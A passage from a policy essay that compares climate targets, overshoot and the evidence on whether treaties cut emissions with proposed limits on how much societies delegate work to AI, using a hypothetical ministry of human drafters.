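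Mehta also acknowledges that capability isn't like money on a balance sheet. An auditor can check a bank's accounts because the bank's assets must equal its liabilities plus its capital. There is no such rule for checking a company's claims about its AI systems. Carbon accounting has a partial equivalent, because researchers can compare reported emissions with the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

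Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, call a ceiling a "risk budget". They divide the acceptable risk of a single AI system among its data, its hardware and its model, and propose monitoring software that intervenes when any of the three exceeds its share. The limit applies to current risk, not a running total, so a system that was over its limit yesterday can be within it today. The toy model suggests that a ceiling is the right kind of limit for something people can recover from. But Banerjee and Raju limit the expected harm from one system, which the software must infer from the system's behavior.

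| Budget | What it counts | Whose total | Does the allowance renew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon budget | Carbon dioxide emitted | The world's | No |
| Campos and colleagues | Probability of harm times severity | One developer's | Yes, for example each year |
| Mohammadi and Bindschaedler | Loss that remains after recovery | One owner's agents | Yes, each period |
| Mehta | Computing power, autonomy and reach | Each system's, also combined across companies | No fixed allowance, but safeguards increase with risk |
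| Banerjee and Raju | Expected harm | One system's | It is a ceiling at each moment |

None of these proposals caps how much a society delegates to AI, and stricter versions would not either. They count accidents, misuse and financial losses, or the features of AI systems that make such harm more likely. Suppose a few companies sold accounting systems that never made a mistake, and every firm in a country dismissed its accountants, leaving nobody who could check the accounts. The systems would use up almost none of the budget that Campos and colleagues or Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose, because they had caused no damage.

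## What happens when a limit is passed?

At the current rate of emissions, people will use up the carbon budget for 1.5°C in less than four years. Governments therefore have to decide what to do about a limit they are about to exceed.

### Where warming stands against 1.5°C

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, combined several temperature records and estimated that 2024 was 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 average and 2025 was 1.43°C above it, each ±0.13°C, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *'전례 없는' '극단' '최악' '가중'…기후변화 대응 의지 있나*. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) gives about 1.47°C for January to September 2026. That figure does not include the latest effects of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperatures.

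The figure for the whole year will probably be higher. The EU's Copernicus service expects 1.56 to 1.61°C, with about a 20% chance of matching or passing 2024, according to Primorski dnevnik's *Letošnje leto bo verjetno drugo najtoplejše v zgodovini* (2026). Rohde (2026), in *October 2026 Temperature Update*, calls a new record "almost certain". The warmest years are so close in temperature that small differences in method can change their ranking.

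The Paris limit concerns long-term warming, so a single year above 1.5°C doesn't breach it. If one year were enough, the world would have broken the limit in 2024 and complied with it again in 2025, when the temperature was 0.12°C lower on WMO's figures, even though people kept adding carbon dioxide to the air.

Scientists usually average temperatures over about 20 years to even out El Niño and other natural swings, so they can't confirm that warming has passed a limit until about a decade later. The average for 2016–2035 describes the climate at about the end of 2025 but can't be calculated from measurements until 2036. The UN Environment Programme used projections instead, and concluded in October 2026 that long-term warming would exceed 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C whatever governments now did.

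### Going over and coming back

In an overshoot, people first cut carbon dioxide emissions to net zero, and warming roughly stops. They then remove more carbon dioxide than they emit, and the temperature slowly falls.

Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) describes the scenario with the lowest overshoot in UNEP's report. In that scenario, warming has a 66% chance of peaking no higher than 1.7 to 1.8°C, around the middle of the century, and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100. Greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Countries would cut them by 11 to 15% if they kept their latest pledges in full.

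People would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, about eight years of global emissions, and store it permanently. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, removing that much would lower the temperature by about 0.14°C, if removal cools the planet as much as emission warms it and none of the removal has to offset continuing emissions.

*Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) reports that methods other than planting forests remove only about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At that rate, removing 320 billion tonnes would take 160,000 years. Forests can take up much more, but they compete with farms for land, and fires can put the carbon back in the air.

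The amount of removal needed also depends on how strongly the climate responds to emissions, which nobody knows exactly. Schleussner and colleagues ran a simple climate model 2,237 times with different plausible settings and the same emissions, which reached net zero in 2060. In the middle case, warming peaked close to 1.5°C without any net removal. In about a quarter of the runs, getting back to 1.5°C by 2100 required at least 400 billion tonnes of net removal.

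Published overshoot figures usually describe the middle case. For instance, when the IPCC calls an overshoot "limited", it means warming exceeds 1.5°C by up to about 0.1°C if the climate responds as expected. Schleussner and colleagues want governments to build the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in case the climate responds more strongly.

### What does not reverse

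Even if the temperature returns to 1.5°C, the sea will be higher than if warming had never passed that level, because ice sheets and the deep ocean respond over centuries. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that each century spent above 1.5°C adds about 40 cm to sea level in 2300, on top of a rise of about 80 cm without any overshoot. Thawing permafrost and warming peat would also release greenhouse gases, but these would add only about 0.02°C of warming by 2300 for each century of overshoot.

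Living things recover slowly as well. *Risks to biodiversity from temperature overshoot pathways* (Meyer, Bentley and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 30,000 species in a scenario where warming temporarily passes 2°C, and found that dangerous temperatures reached the species suddenly but receded gradually. Later cooling also can't bring back people who died in heatwaves during the overshoot.

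Lowering the global temperature after it passes a limit still helps. A decline of 0.03 to 0.04°C per decade would avoid about 40 cm of sea-level rise by 2300, compared with staying at the peak temperature. But at that pace, a fall of 0.2°C takes 50 to 67 years. Schleussner and colleagues point out that few governments plan that far ahead, and that the EU's strategy for adapting to climate change covers three decades. Someone designing a hospital today therefore has to prepare it for the climate at peak warming.

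### Tipping risk by height and length

In *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, Möller, Högner and colleagues (2024) modelled four tipping elements: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon. Their equations have the same fold and hysteresis as the simple model of tipping, but also let the elements affect one another. They ran the model thousands of times with different thresholds, speeds and links. They measured risk as the share of runs in which at least one of the four elements had tipped by 2300.

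| Emissions path | Peak warming | Back below 1.5°C | Tipping risk by 2300 (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid cuts | Under 1.6°C | By 2100 | Under 1% (0–7%) |
| Rapid cuts and heavy carbon removal | 1.67°C | By 2100 | 2% (up to 10%) |
| Gradual cuts | 1.70°C | In 2215 | 4% (0–24%) |
| Policies of 2020 until 2100, then a return to 1.5°C | 3.30°C | After 2100 | 45% (23–71%) |

The two paths that peak at about 1.7°C differ mainly in how long the overshoot lasts. The path that takes until 2215 to return has twice the central estimate of tipping risk, and the upper end of its range is 24% rather than 10%. A quick return keeps the risk low because a slow system may not have time to tip. The risk also rises with the peak temperature. Each extra 0.1°C adds about 1 to 1.5 percentage points while the peak is below 2°C, and more than 3 points above 2.5°C.

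The pattern is more reliable than the percentages because the thresholds come from the wide ranges in the 2022 assessment by Armstrong McKay and colleagues. Möller and colleagues also leave out deforestation and the possibility that fast warming tips a system early, so the risks may be higher than they estimate.

Their results also suggest that 1.5°C is not a safe level to return to. When they held warming at exactly 1.5°C, with no overshoot, the chance that something would tip within 50,000 years was more than 50%. They conclude that minimising the long-term risk would require bringing warming back below 1°C.

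### When the deadline passes

In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) trace how people defined "dangerous" climate change by a temperature limit, then converted that limit into a carbon budget and the budget into a countdown. In 2018 the IPCC estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. News outlets took the early end of that range and reported in headlines that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe.

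Asayama and colleagues worry that deadlines encourage emergency politics, in which a government can use a declared emergency to justify authoritarian rule or solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). They also expect cynicism if the deadline passes without the predicted disaster. They mention fatalism only briefly, remarking that people may feel "resigned to our climate fate" once time runs out. Their article is a commentary that makes these effects plausible but doesn't test them.

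Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) describes a deadline that had already passed. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions continued to rise or even stayed level after 2020. No disaster occurred at the end of 2020, but the warning was still reasonable, since UNEP concluded six years later that governments could no longer avoid a substantial overshoot of 1.5°C.

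Asayama and colleagues also predicted that policy-makers facing a tight deadline would try to extend it, for instance by allowing an overshoot. Similarly, UNEP now measures progress by comparing countries' pledges with a path that overshoots 1.5°C and comes back. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of UNEP's summary, puts the gap between the two in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases. It would have been 25 billion tonnes when measured against the previous path.

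UNEP had good reason to change the comparison, because the old path assumed emissions cuts starting in 2020 that governments never made. But the change shrank the gap by over a third, even though no government had done more.

### Keeping 1.5°C as the standard

One response is to keep the limit and treat any time above it as a failure to be corrected. Schleussner and colleagues, including the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj, read the Paris Agreement this way. In *Overconfidence in overshoot*, Rogelj (2023) calls the risks of overshooting the limit dangerous and underappreciated.

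In July 2025 the UN's highest court, the International Court of Justice, gave this view legal support. The Paris Agreement lists 1.5°C second, as a goal to pursue, but the judges noted that governments had resolved in later decisions to aim for it, and concluded that it was the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal". They also said the Paris temperature goals gave concrete form to the 1992 convention's aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate.

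Passing 1.5°C does not by itself put any particular country in breach, because the goal applies to all the parties together. Many of each country's own obligations are duties of conduct. A country breaches them if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, but not if it does everything it can and the world misses the goal anyway. These duties continue to apply after 1.5°C is passed, because a government can still be doing too little at 1.6°C.

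That is the best argument for keeping the number. Vulnerable countries can also continue to cite it against large emitters. The Brussels Times' headline *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, making the same point.

Carbon Brief's *ICJ* notes that the opinion doesn't bind governments, and the Oxford legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani thinks its practical effect may be weak because countries still largely determine their own pledges. It is also easy for a government to promise a return below the limit when later governments would have to do most of the work. Axios' *The dangers of "overshooting" the Paris climate targets* (2024) reports that three British scientists, including the former IPCC chair Robert Watson, called it a mistake to rely on unproven technology to cool the planet afterwards.

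### Choosing a new number

Mike Hulme, one of Asayama's co-authors, told Grist that 1.5°C was always impossible, or nearly impossible, to achieve. If he is right, governments could adopt a limit they can still keep. A ceiling of 1.7°C on peak warming, for example, would determine how much they can emit before the temperature starts to fall. A goal of returning to 1.5°C by 2100 doesn't limit how high the temperature can rise first.

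A new limit could also be lower. Möller and colleagues' results support an eventual return to below 1°C, so governments might reasonably use what researchers have learned since the Paris Agreement to set one limit for peak warming and a stricter one for the long run.

Raising a limit once makes it easier to raise again. A government that saw 1.7°C replace 1.5°C might delay expensive emissions cuts because it expected 1.9°C to follow. The small island states would also lose the limit they campaigned for, just after a court had recognised it.

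### Counting every increment

Hulme does not want another numerical target. He argues that people care about how the climate affects their lives, not about global temperature. Others less critical of targets also stress that each further bit of warming matters, whether or not the world has passed a limit. UNEP's summary says that exceeding 1.5°C "does not mark a single uniform state of risk".

The evidence fits a gradual rise in risk better than a sharp threshold. UNEP estimates that each year of carbon dioxide emissions at current levels adds about 0.02°C to peak warming. In Möller and colleagues' model, that much extra warming raises the risk of tipping by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points while the peak is below 2°C. Preventing a year of emissions is therefore worth as much effort the year after the world passes 1.5°C as the year before. Describing the risk this way also avoids setting a deadline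 that people could mock once it passes.

A finance minister can always argue that one more airport would add less than a thousandth of a degree of warming. Counting each increment of warming shows that the airport does some harm, but the government still needs a carbon budget or a carbon price to decide whether to build it.

The ICJ judges recalled that every increment of warming matters and that even 1.5°C is not safe for most countries, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service on UN negotiations. They still named 1.5°C as the goal. It makes sense to combine the two ideas, because further action is worthwhile when every increment matters, but countries also need a goal to tell how much action is enough.

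### Coming back from too much delegation

After passing a limit on delegation to AI, people could return only if they were still able to decide to take functions back and still knew how to perform them. An overshoot could damage both abilities. If AI warns that human staff would do worse, officials who have relied on its advice for years may be unable to judge whether that is true, and the staff who could have proved it wrong may have left.

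Deadlines would also be riskier for AI than for climate change. Any announced date could pass with incomes rising and no disaster, even as relative disempowerment continued, so people would have good reason to think the warning was false. If a government instead declared an emergency and took sweeping powers to stop AI, it might reduce citizens' influence over the state, which the limit was partly meant to protect.

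An invented example helps to compare the three responses. A justice ministry has 40 lawyers, each of whom drafts five laws or regulations a year. A national rule requires people to draft at least half of these 200 texts, which takes 20 lawyers. AI drafts are quick and accurate, so the ministry stops replacing lawyers who leave. By the time auditors check, only eight lawyers remain and AI is drafting 160 texts a year.

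To return to the limit, the ministry must get back to 20 drafters. If training takes four years and each drafter can train one person at a time, the eight drafters become 16 after four years and can reach 20 after eight. If only two had been left, the return would have taken 16 years. With none left, the ministry would have to find teachers elsewhere.

Some effects would outlast the return. Three years at 160 texts a year would leave 480 AI-drafted texts, which the new drafters might have to review while writing others. The minister would also have to order the return, even though parliament might by then rely on the same AI system to explain its bills. A safer rule would start the training automatically when the number of drafters fell below 20. It would also keep a few experienced teachers in reserve, much as Schleussner and colleagues want governments to build spare capacity for carbon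 removal.

The ministry could set a new limit by lowering the minimum human share from 50% to 20%, which its eight drafters already meet. This might be sensible if the 50% was a guess and experience shows that AI drafts contain fewer mistakes. A 20% limit that the ministry enforces may protect more skill than a 50% limit that it ignores.

However, the ministry should be able to justify the new figure without citing its current staffing. For example, it could show that it needs eight drafters because it might have to write 40 urgent texts a year while the AI system is out of service. If it chose eight only because eight drafters remain, it could use the same reasoning to lower the figure to four when only four remain.

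The ministry could drop the limit and estimate how much longer each further departure would make its recovery. Losing ten of its 20 drafters would add four years to the time needed to get back to 20, and losing one of its last two would add just as much. The ministry would then see that the last departures delay recovery the most, without needing to know where any tipping point was.

A government could lose all its drafters one post at a time. Every year, the finance ministry could show that cutting one more post would save money immediately, while the harm would be a slower recovery from an emergency that might never happen. Each cut might look reasonable, and no rule would require the ministry to stop before the last drafter left.

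## Did climate targets change emissions?

Governments endorsed a global temperature limit in 2009. Emissions are higher now than they were then, but they might have risen further without the limit. To credit a target with a reduction, researchers would have to show that emissions ended up lower than they would otherwise have been, that climate policy was the reason, and that governments adopted the policy because of the target. The evidence is strongest for the first of these claims and weakest for the last.

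### Emissions and projected warming

Emissions have not clearly fallen. In 2025, people emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That was slightly less than in 2024, but the estimate could be off by 5.5 billion tonnes, which is more than the difference. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others raised theirs by 7.2 billion (Desdemona Despair).

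The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by 0.4% in 2026. Most of the decline comes from oil, after war involving Iran disrupted supplies. Peat fires and forest damage in Southeast Asia more than offset it, so total carbon dioxide emissions should still reach a record high. Glen Peters, one of the researchers, says a one-year drop is not a peak unless structural change drives it.

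Emissions growth has slowed, however. Greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 64 billion tonnes, more than 5 billion tonnes above the actual level. That difference is a rough upper estimate of the Paris Agreement's effect, because it also includes everything else that slowed growth, such as the pandemic and China's weaker demand for steel and cement.

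Projections of future warming have improved more than emissions have. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for around 4°C, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, or 3 to 3.5°C, according to UNEP's 2025 announcement. The projection has therefore fallen by between 0.2 and 1.2°C, depending on the starting point.

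The last three editions of UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report show how much the projections can move:

| Edition | Warming by 2100 under current policies | If countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

If countries also met their longer-term net-zero promises, warming would be about 2.1°C (Mail & Guardian). Half a degree of the projected improvement therefore depends on promises that are mostly due after today's leaders leave office.

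### Cheaper technology and moving baselines

Some of the changes in the table have nothing to do with climate action. The summary of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that year's improvement to changes in method, and projects that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement will cancel another 0.1°C. Countries' new pledges had "barely moved the needle". In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, co-author Anne Olhoff explains that the outlook worsened again in 2026 because of the withdrawal and because researchers had revised past emissions upwards.

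Revisions to emissions estimates can be larger than the changes people want to measure. The latest carbon budget raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because cement seems to reabsorb less carbon dioxide than researchers had thought (Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026)). This revision is about twice the fall projected for 2026.

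The choice of baseline can also exaggerate progress. Many studies once used a scenario with about 5°C of warming as "business as usual". Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that this scenario had become implausible, because it assumed coal use would increase fivefold by the end of the century. Comparing emissions with it makes governments appear to have prevented a lot of warming that was never likely. But baselines can be too low. Emissions are now above all the main baselines in a newer set of scenarios, including the one called "High" (Katz-Rosene, 2026, *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*).

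The growth of clean technology is better established. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add, and half of that saving is in China. Nobody has cleanly divided the improvement in projected warming between technology and policy, partly because policy made the technology cheaper. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) broke down the causes of the fall in solar panel prices between 1980 and 2012, and concluded that policies to expand the market, such as subsidies for solar electricity, had played a central role.

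A temperature target could therefore have reduced emissions in countries that never tried to meet it. If Germany subsidises solar panels, manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply, and a factory owner in Pakistan may later buy some just to save money. A study comparing countries with and without targets would miss this effect, because the Pakistani panels would count as having been installed without a target.

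### What did the Kyoto Protocol achieve?

The Kyoto Protocol is easier to study than the Paris Agreement because it gave binding limits to some countries and none to others. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, an opinion piece on lessons for AI summits, says many countries missed their Kyoto targets. However, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that all 36 countries that fully participated formally complied, though nine had to buy emission credits from abroad.

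However, compliance is weak evidence that the protocol worked. The limits used 1990 as their baseline, just before the Soviet bloc's economies collapsed, so Russia and Ukraine were far below their limits before they had done anything about the climate. Other countries may have accepted limits because they expected their emissions to fall anyway.

*Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) tried to deal with this second problem. It used data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007, and predicted which would take on Kyoto commitments from their membership of the International Criminal Court. Countries that like joining treaties tend to join both Kyoto and the court, but joining a war-crimes court shouldn't directly affect how much coal a country burns. Comparing countries by their predicted commitment should therefore remove much of the bias from countries choosing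 their own limits.

Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto commitments reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. But its carbon footprint, which includes emissions from making the goods it imports, did not fall. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. If a country closes a steelworks and buys the same steel from abroad, its domestic emissions fall, but global emissions may not. They concluded that the protocol had at best no effect on global emissions.

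In *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, Almer and Winkler (2017) compared countries that had Kyoto targets with "synthetic" versions of them. Each synthetic country was a combination of places without targets, weighted so that their combined emissions matched the real country's in earlier years. If the real country later emitted less than the synthetic one, the target might be the reason. Almer and Winkler found very little evidence of a reduction among the major emitters with binding targets.

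Yet in *The Kyoto protocol*, Maamoun (2019) used a more general version of the same method and found that countries with targets emitted about 7% less than they would have without the protocol. The results differ partly because researchers must choose which countries to compare, what start date to assume for the effect, and whether to estimate one average effect or a separate one for each country. A modest average reduction could also be hard to detect in any one large country.

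Kyoto probably lowered emissions somewhat in the countries with targets, but its effect on global emissions was probably smaller and may have been zero. An estimate of the domestic effect cannot establish a global one unless it also accounts for the emissions from making traded goods.

AI regulation could have the same problem. If one country limited how much work its accounting firms could delegate to AI, the firms might buy the work from firms abroad that used AI for all of it. The country's official delegation figures would stay within the limit, but its accountants would lose work and the people who relied on the accounts would be just as dependent on AI.

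### Do climate laws and policies work?

The evidence that particular policies reduce emissions is stronger. *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) compared the number of climate laws in 133 countries with those countries' emissions between 1999 and 2016. Each additional law was associated with a 0.78% reduction in carbon dioxide per unit of economic output during its first three years, and 1.79% after that. The paper estimated that by 2016 these laws were lowering annual emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes, about a sixth of that year's fossil fuel emissions.

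That is a large effect, but the study counts a minor planning rule and a national carbon tax equally. Governments might also pass more laws once clean energy becomes affordable, in which case some of the reduction in emissions would be due to cheaper technology rather than the laws. The study found the effect mainly in countries with strong rule of law, as one would expect if enforcement matters.

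*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser et al., 2024) looked for sudden drops in emissions instead. The study used a database of about 1,500 policies that 41 countries introduced between 1998 and 2022. It used machine learning to search for drops in four sectors (buildings, electricity, industry and transport) that growth, energy prices and similar factors did not explain. It then checked whether the country had introduced or tightened policies at about the same time.

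The study found 63 large drops in emissions, totalling 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Policies usually cut emissions more when combined. Bans on coal power or petrol cars, for instance, did not produce large reductions alone, but did when governments added taxes or other price incentives. The study cites Britain's electricity sector, where the government combined a minimum carbon price with a plan to end coal power.

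The method detects only large, abrupt changes, so the other 1,400 or so policies may still have reduced emissions. It would miss, for example, a building standard that saves a little energy in every new house for thirty years. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, despite the large gap between 5.9 billion tonnes a year and at most 1.8 billion in total. The larger estimate includes every gradual change that goes with new laws, and may be too high, while the smaller one includes only large, abrupt changes.

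### Did the targets lead to the policies?

Some links between a climate target and a policy are well documented. The European Union set up its emissions trading system, which makes power stations and factories pay for permits to emit, mainly to meet its binding Kyoto commitments. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, estimated that the system prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of emissions.

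The temperature goals have also influenced some decisions. After the IPCC reported in 2018 that keeping warming to about 1.5°C would require net-zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050, the British government asked its advisory committee what the Paris Agreement implied for the country. The committee recommended net zero by 2050, and in 2019 parliament adopted that target in place of an 80% cut.

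The environmental group Urgenda sued the Dutch government for doing too little to cut emissions. The courts ordered a cut of at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020, based on the internationally accepted 2°C limit and IPCC findings on how far rich countries had to cut emissions to meet it. The government closed a coal power station in Amsterdam years early to help comply. The case shows that a global temperature limit can lead to a legally binding emissions cut in one country, although the Dutch cut is tiny on a global scale.

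The opposite also happens when governments base their targets on the emissions they already expect. Rogelj (2026), summarising UNEP's latest report, writes that countries on track to meet their pledges typically chose pledges much weaker than what current trends would deliver. A country already heading for a 30% cut in emissions will meet a 20% pledge without changing anything. Keeping a pledge is therefore poor evidence that the pledge had an effect.

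UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy and new policies, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). The claim is plausible but hard to test, because almost every country joined the agreement within a few years, leaving no good comparison group. Comparing emissions before and after 2015 would not separate the agreement's effect from that of other changes, such as solar panels and batteries becoming much cheaper.

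The effect of the 1.5°C goal is even harder to isolate, because the same treaty contains the 2°C limit, national pledges and regular reviews. No causal study has convincingly separated its effect from theirs. The British case suggests that the goal may well have prompted net-zero laws that a 2°C goal alone would not have, but nobody can say how many tonnes of emissions this avoided.

### Countries that leave, and a conference without a deal

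The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. In 1997 its Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would bind rich countries without also requiring commitments from developing ones, including China. Canada ratified the protocol, which gave it a binding limit, but withdrew at the end of 2012, when its emissions were far above that limit. Its environment minister had said that staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on emissions credits.

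The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in 2021, and left again in January 2026. The Trump administration has also announced its withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention. In response, UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculations with projections based on current policies. This made the global gap between pledges and policies look smaller (Mail & Guardian).

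American emissions have not followed treaty membership closely. In 2025, before the second withdrawal took effect, they rose by 133 million tonnes, more than any other country's, because demand for electricity grew and power companies burned more coal. In 2026, the country's first year outside the treaty, its fossil carbon dioxide emissions are expected to fall by 1.3%. Withdrawal is more likely to affect emissions slowly, by allowing the government to drop policies that would have reduced them in the 2030s.

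The remaining parties could not agree on a general political statement at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey. The conference ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, and was the first since Copenhagen in 2009 to finish without one. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil exporters had blocked any mention of moving away from fossil fuels, and more than 130 parties, including the EU and many small island states, rejected a draft that left it out (European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026)).

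*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU instead. Chatterjee and Kung say the EU threatened to walk out, while many developing countries were willing to accept the text despite its weaknesses on finance. The two accounts come from the European Parliament's research service and a network that campaigns for developing countries, so neither is neutral. Both describe the same underlying problem. The conference decides by consensus, so a determined minority can block anything.

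The rejected draft acknowledged that warming would overshoot 1.5°C and said countries should limit the size and duration of the overshoot. Without it, countries have no new collective statement reaffirming the need to limit warming to 1.5°C (Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026)). The Paris Agreement and the national pledges remain in force, so the failure to adopt the draft has little direct effect on emissions.

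About 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge for electricity to supply 35% of the energy consumers use by 2035 (Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026)). This is the kind of goal Victor and Kennel wanted, one that governments can largely deliver themselves. But the pledge does not require the electricity to be clean, so a country could meet it partly with coal.

### Why groups agree on a goal and then miss it

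In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reproduced this pattern in the laboratory with 400 students in 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips to the group, ten of which cost €0.10 each and ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total was below a threshold, each member lost €15 in a "catastrophe". Before contributing, the students could propose a group target and pledge their own contributions, but neither was binding.

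Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 from each student. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and they learned the exact number after they had contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the size of the loss was certain.

Most groups contributed enough to avoid the catastrophe when they knew the threshold, even when the size of the loss was uncertain. When the threshold was unknown, groups still proposed ambitious targets, but their average contributions fell below 100 chips, the lowest possible threshold, so most of them were certain to suffer the catastrophe.

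The students' incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and a group is about to contribute exactly that many. A student who keeps one expensive chip saves €1, loses the €0.05 payment, and makes each student, including herself, lose €15. Nobody wants to do that, so the students only need to trust one another to contribute.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, keeping that chip raises the chance of catastrophe by only about 1 percentage point. The student's expected loss is €0.15, much less than the €0.95 she saves. The group loses about €2, counting the higher risk and the missing payments. Every student has the same incentive, so the group fails even though everyone would be better off if they all contributed.

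By the same arithmetic, the temptation to keep a chip back disappears when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips, because €15 divided by 16 is roughly what a student saves by doing so. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that narrowing it helped little until it was narrow enough, when behaviour did change sharply. Groups facing a narrow range often avoided the catastrophe, while those facing a wide one almost always suffered it.

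A known threshold does not guarantee success either, because people also have to believe that the loss is likely. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) reports an earlier experiment in which groups of six had to raise €120 over ten rounds without discussing it. If they failed, they risked losing all the money they had kept. Half of the groups succeeded when the risk was 90%, one in ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

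Barrett and Dannenberg later tested the review of pledges, which is central to the Paris Agreement, in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Review affected people's targets and pledges more than their contributions.

### What the games imply for AI

Estimates of a threshold for human influence would have a very wide range. Suppose researchers believed that people could no longer recover their influence once AI made somewhere between 20 and 70% of government decisions, with every value equally likely. If the world consisted of ten countries of equal size, all within that range, one that delegated another 1% of its decisions would raise the worldwide share by 0.1 percentage points and the chance of having passed the threshold by 0.2 percentage points. That country would keep all the savings from delegating but bear only part of the added risk.

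Governments would then be like the students who didn't know the threshold. They might sign a declaration that human influence must not fall below a critical level, but keep delegating to AI anyway. More research would not necessarily change this, because narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 50 points to 40 could leave their incentives much the same.

Cooperation can survive a wider range when the stakes are higher, however. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, holding back would have remained worthwhile until the range reached about 160 chips, which is wider than the range at which they failed to cooperate. A government that expected permanent disempowerment might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty. One that expected its citizens to grow richer while their influence shrank might see little loss to avoid.

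The games are limited evidence about how states behave. The players were students risking a few euros in a single decision, and each decided alone, whereas a government has to satisfy voters, industries and its own ministries. States also deal with one another repeatedly, can use trade to reward or punish, and differ greatly in wealth. Inequality could make cooperation harder. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports another experiment, in which groups with unequal wealth succeeded less often, though pledges helped them.

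The experimenters also told the students the odds, so the students agreed on them. Governments would argue about whether a threshold for human influence exists, which would probably make cooperation harder than in the laboratory. On the other hand, the games leave out local reasons to act. Cutting coal use also gives a city cleaner air, and keeping trained staff lets an agency keep working when its AI system fails.

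The second reason suggests that limits on delegation would have the best chance within single institutions. A hospital that pays to keep enough doctors able to work without AI gets most of the protection itself, so it has less reason to wait for others to act. Its managers could also use regular reversal tests to learn roughly where its own limit lies, within a much narrower range than anyone could give for a whole society. Institutions would still have an incentive to wait when the losses spread beyond any one of them, as they would if the last college that trains doctors for all the hospitals closed.

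## Where does the comparison with climate break down?

In both climate change and gradual disempowerment, many people contribute to a harm that none of them intends. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe "systemic" risks that arise as AI spreads through economies and governments, and note that responsibility for them becomes too diffuse for ordinary accountability to work. One driver who stopped driving, or one firm that stopped automating its accounts office, would change almost nothing.

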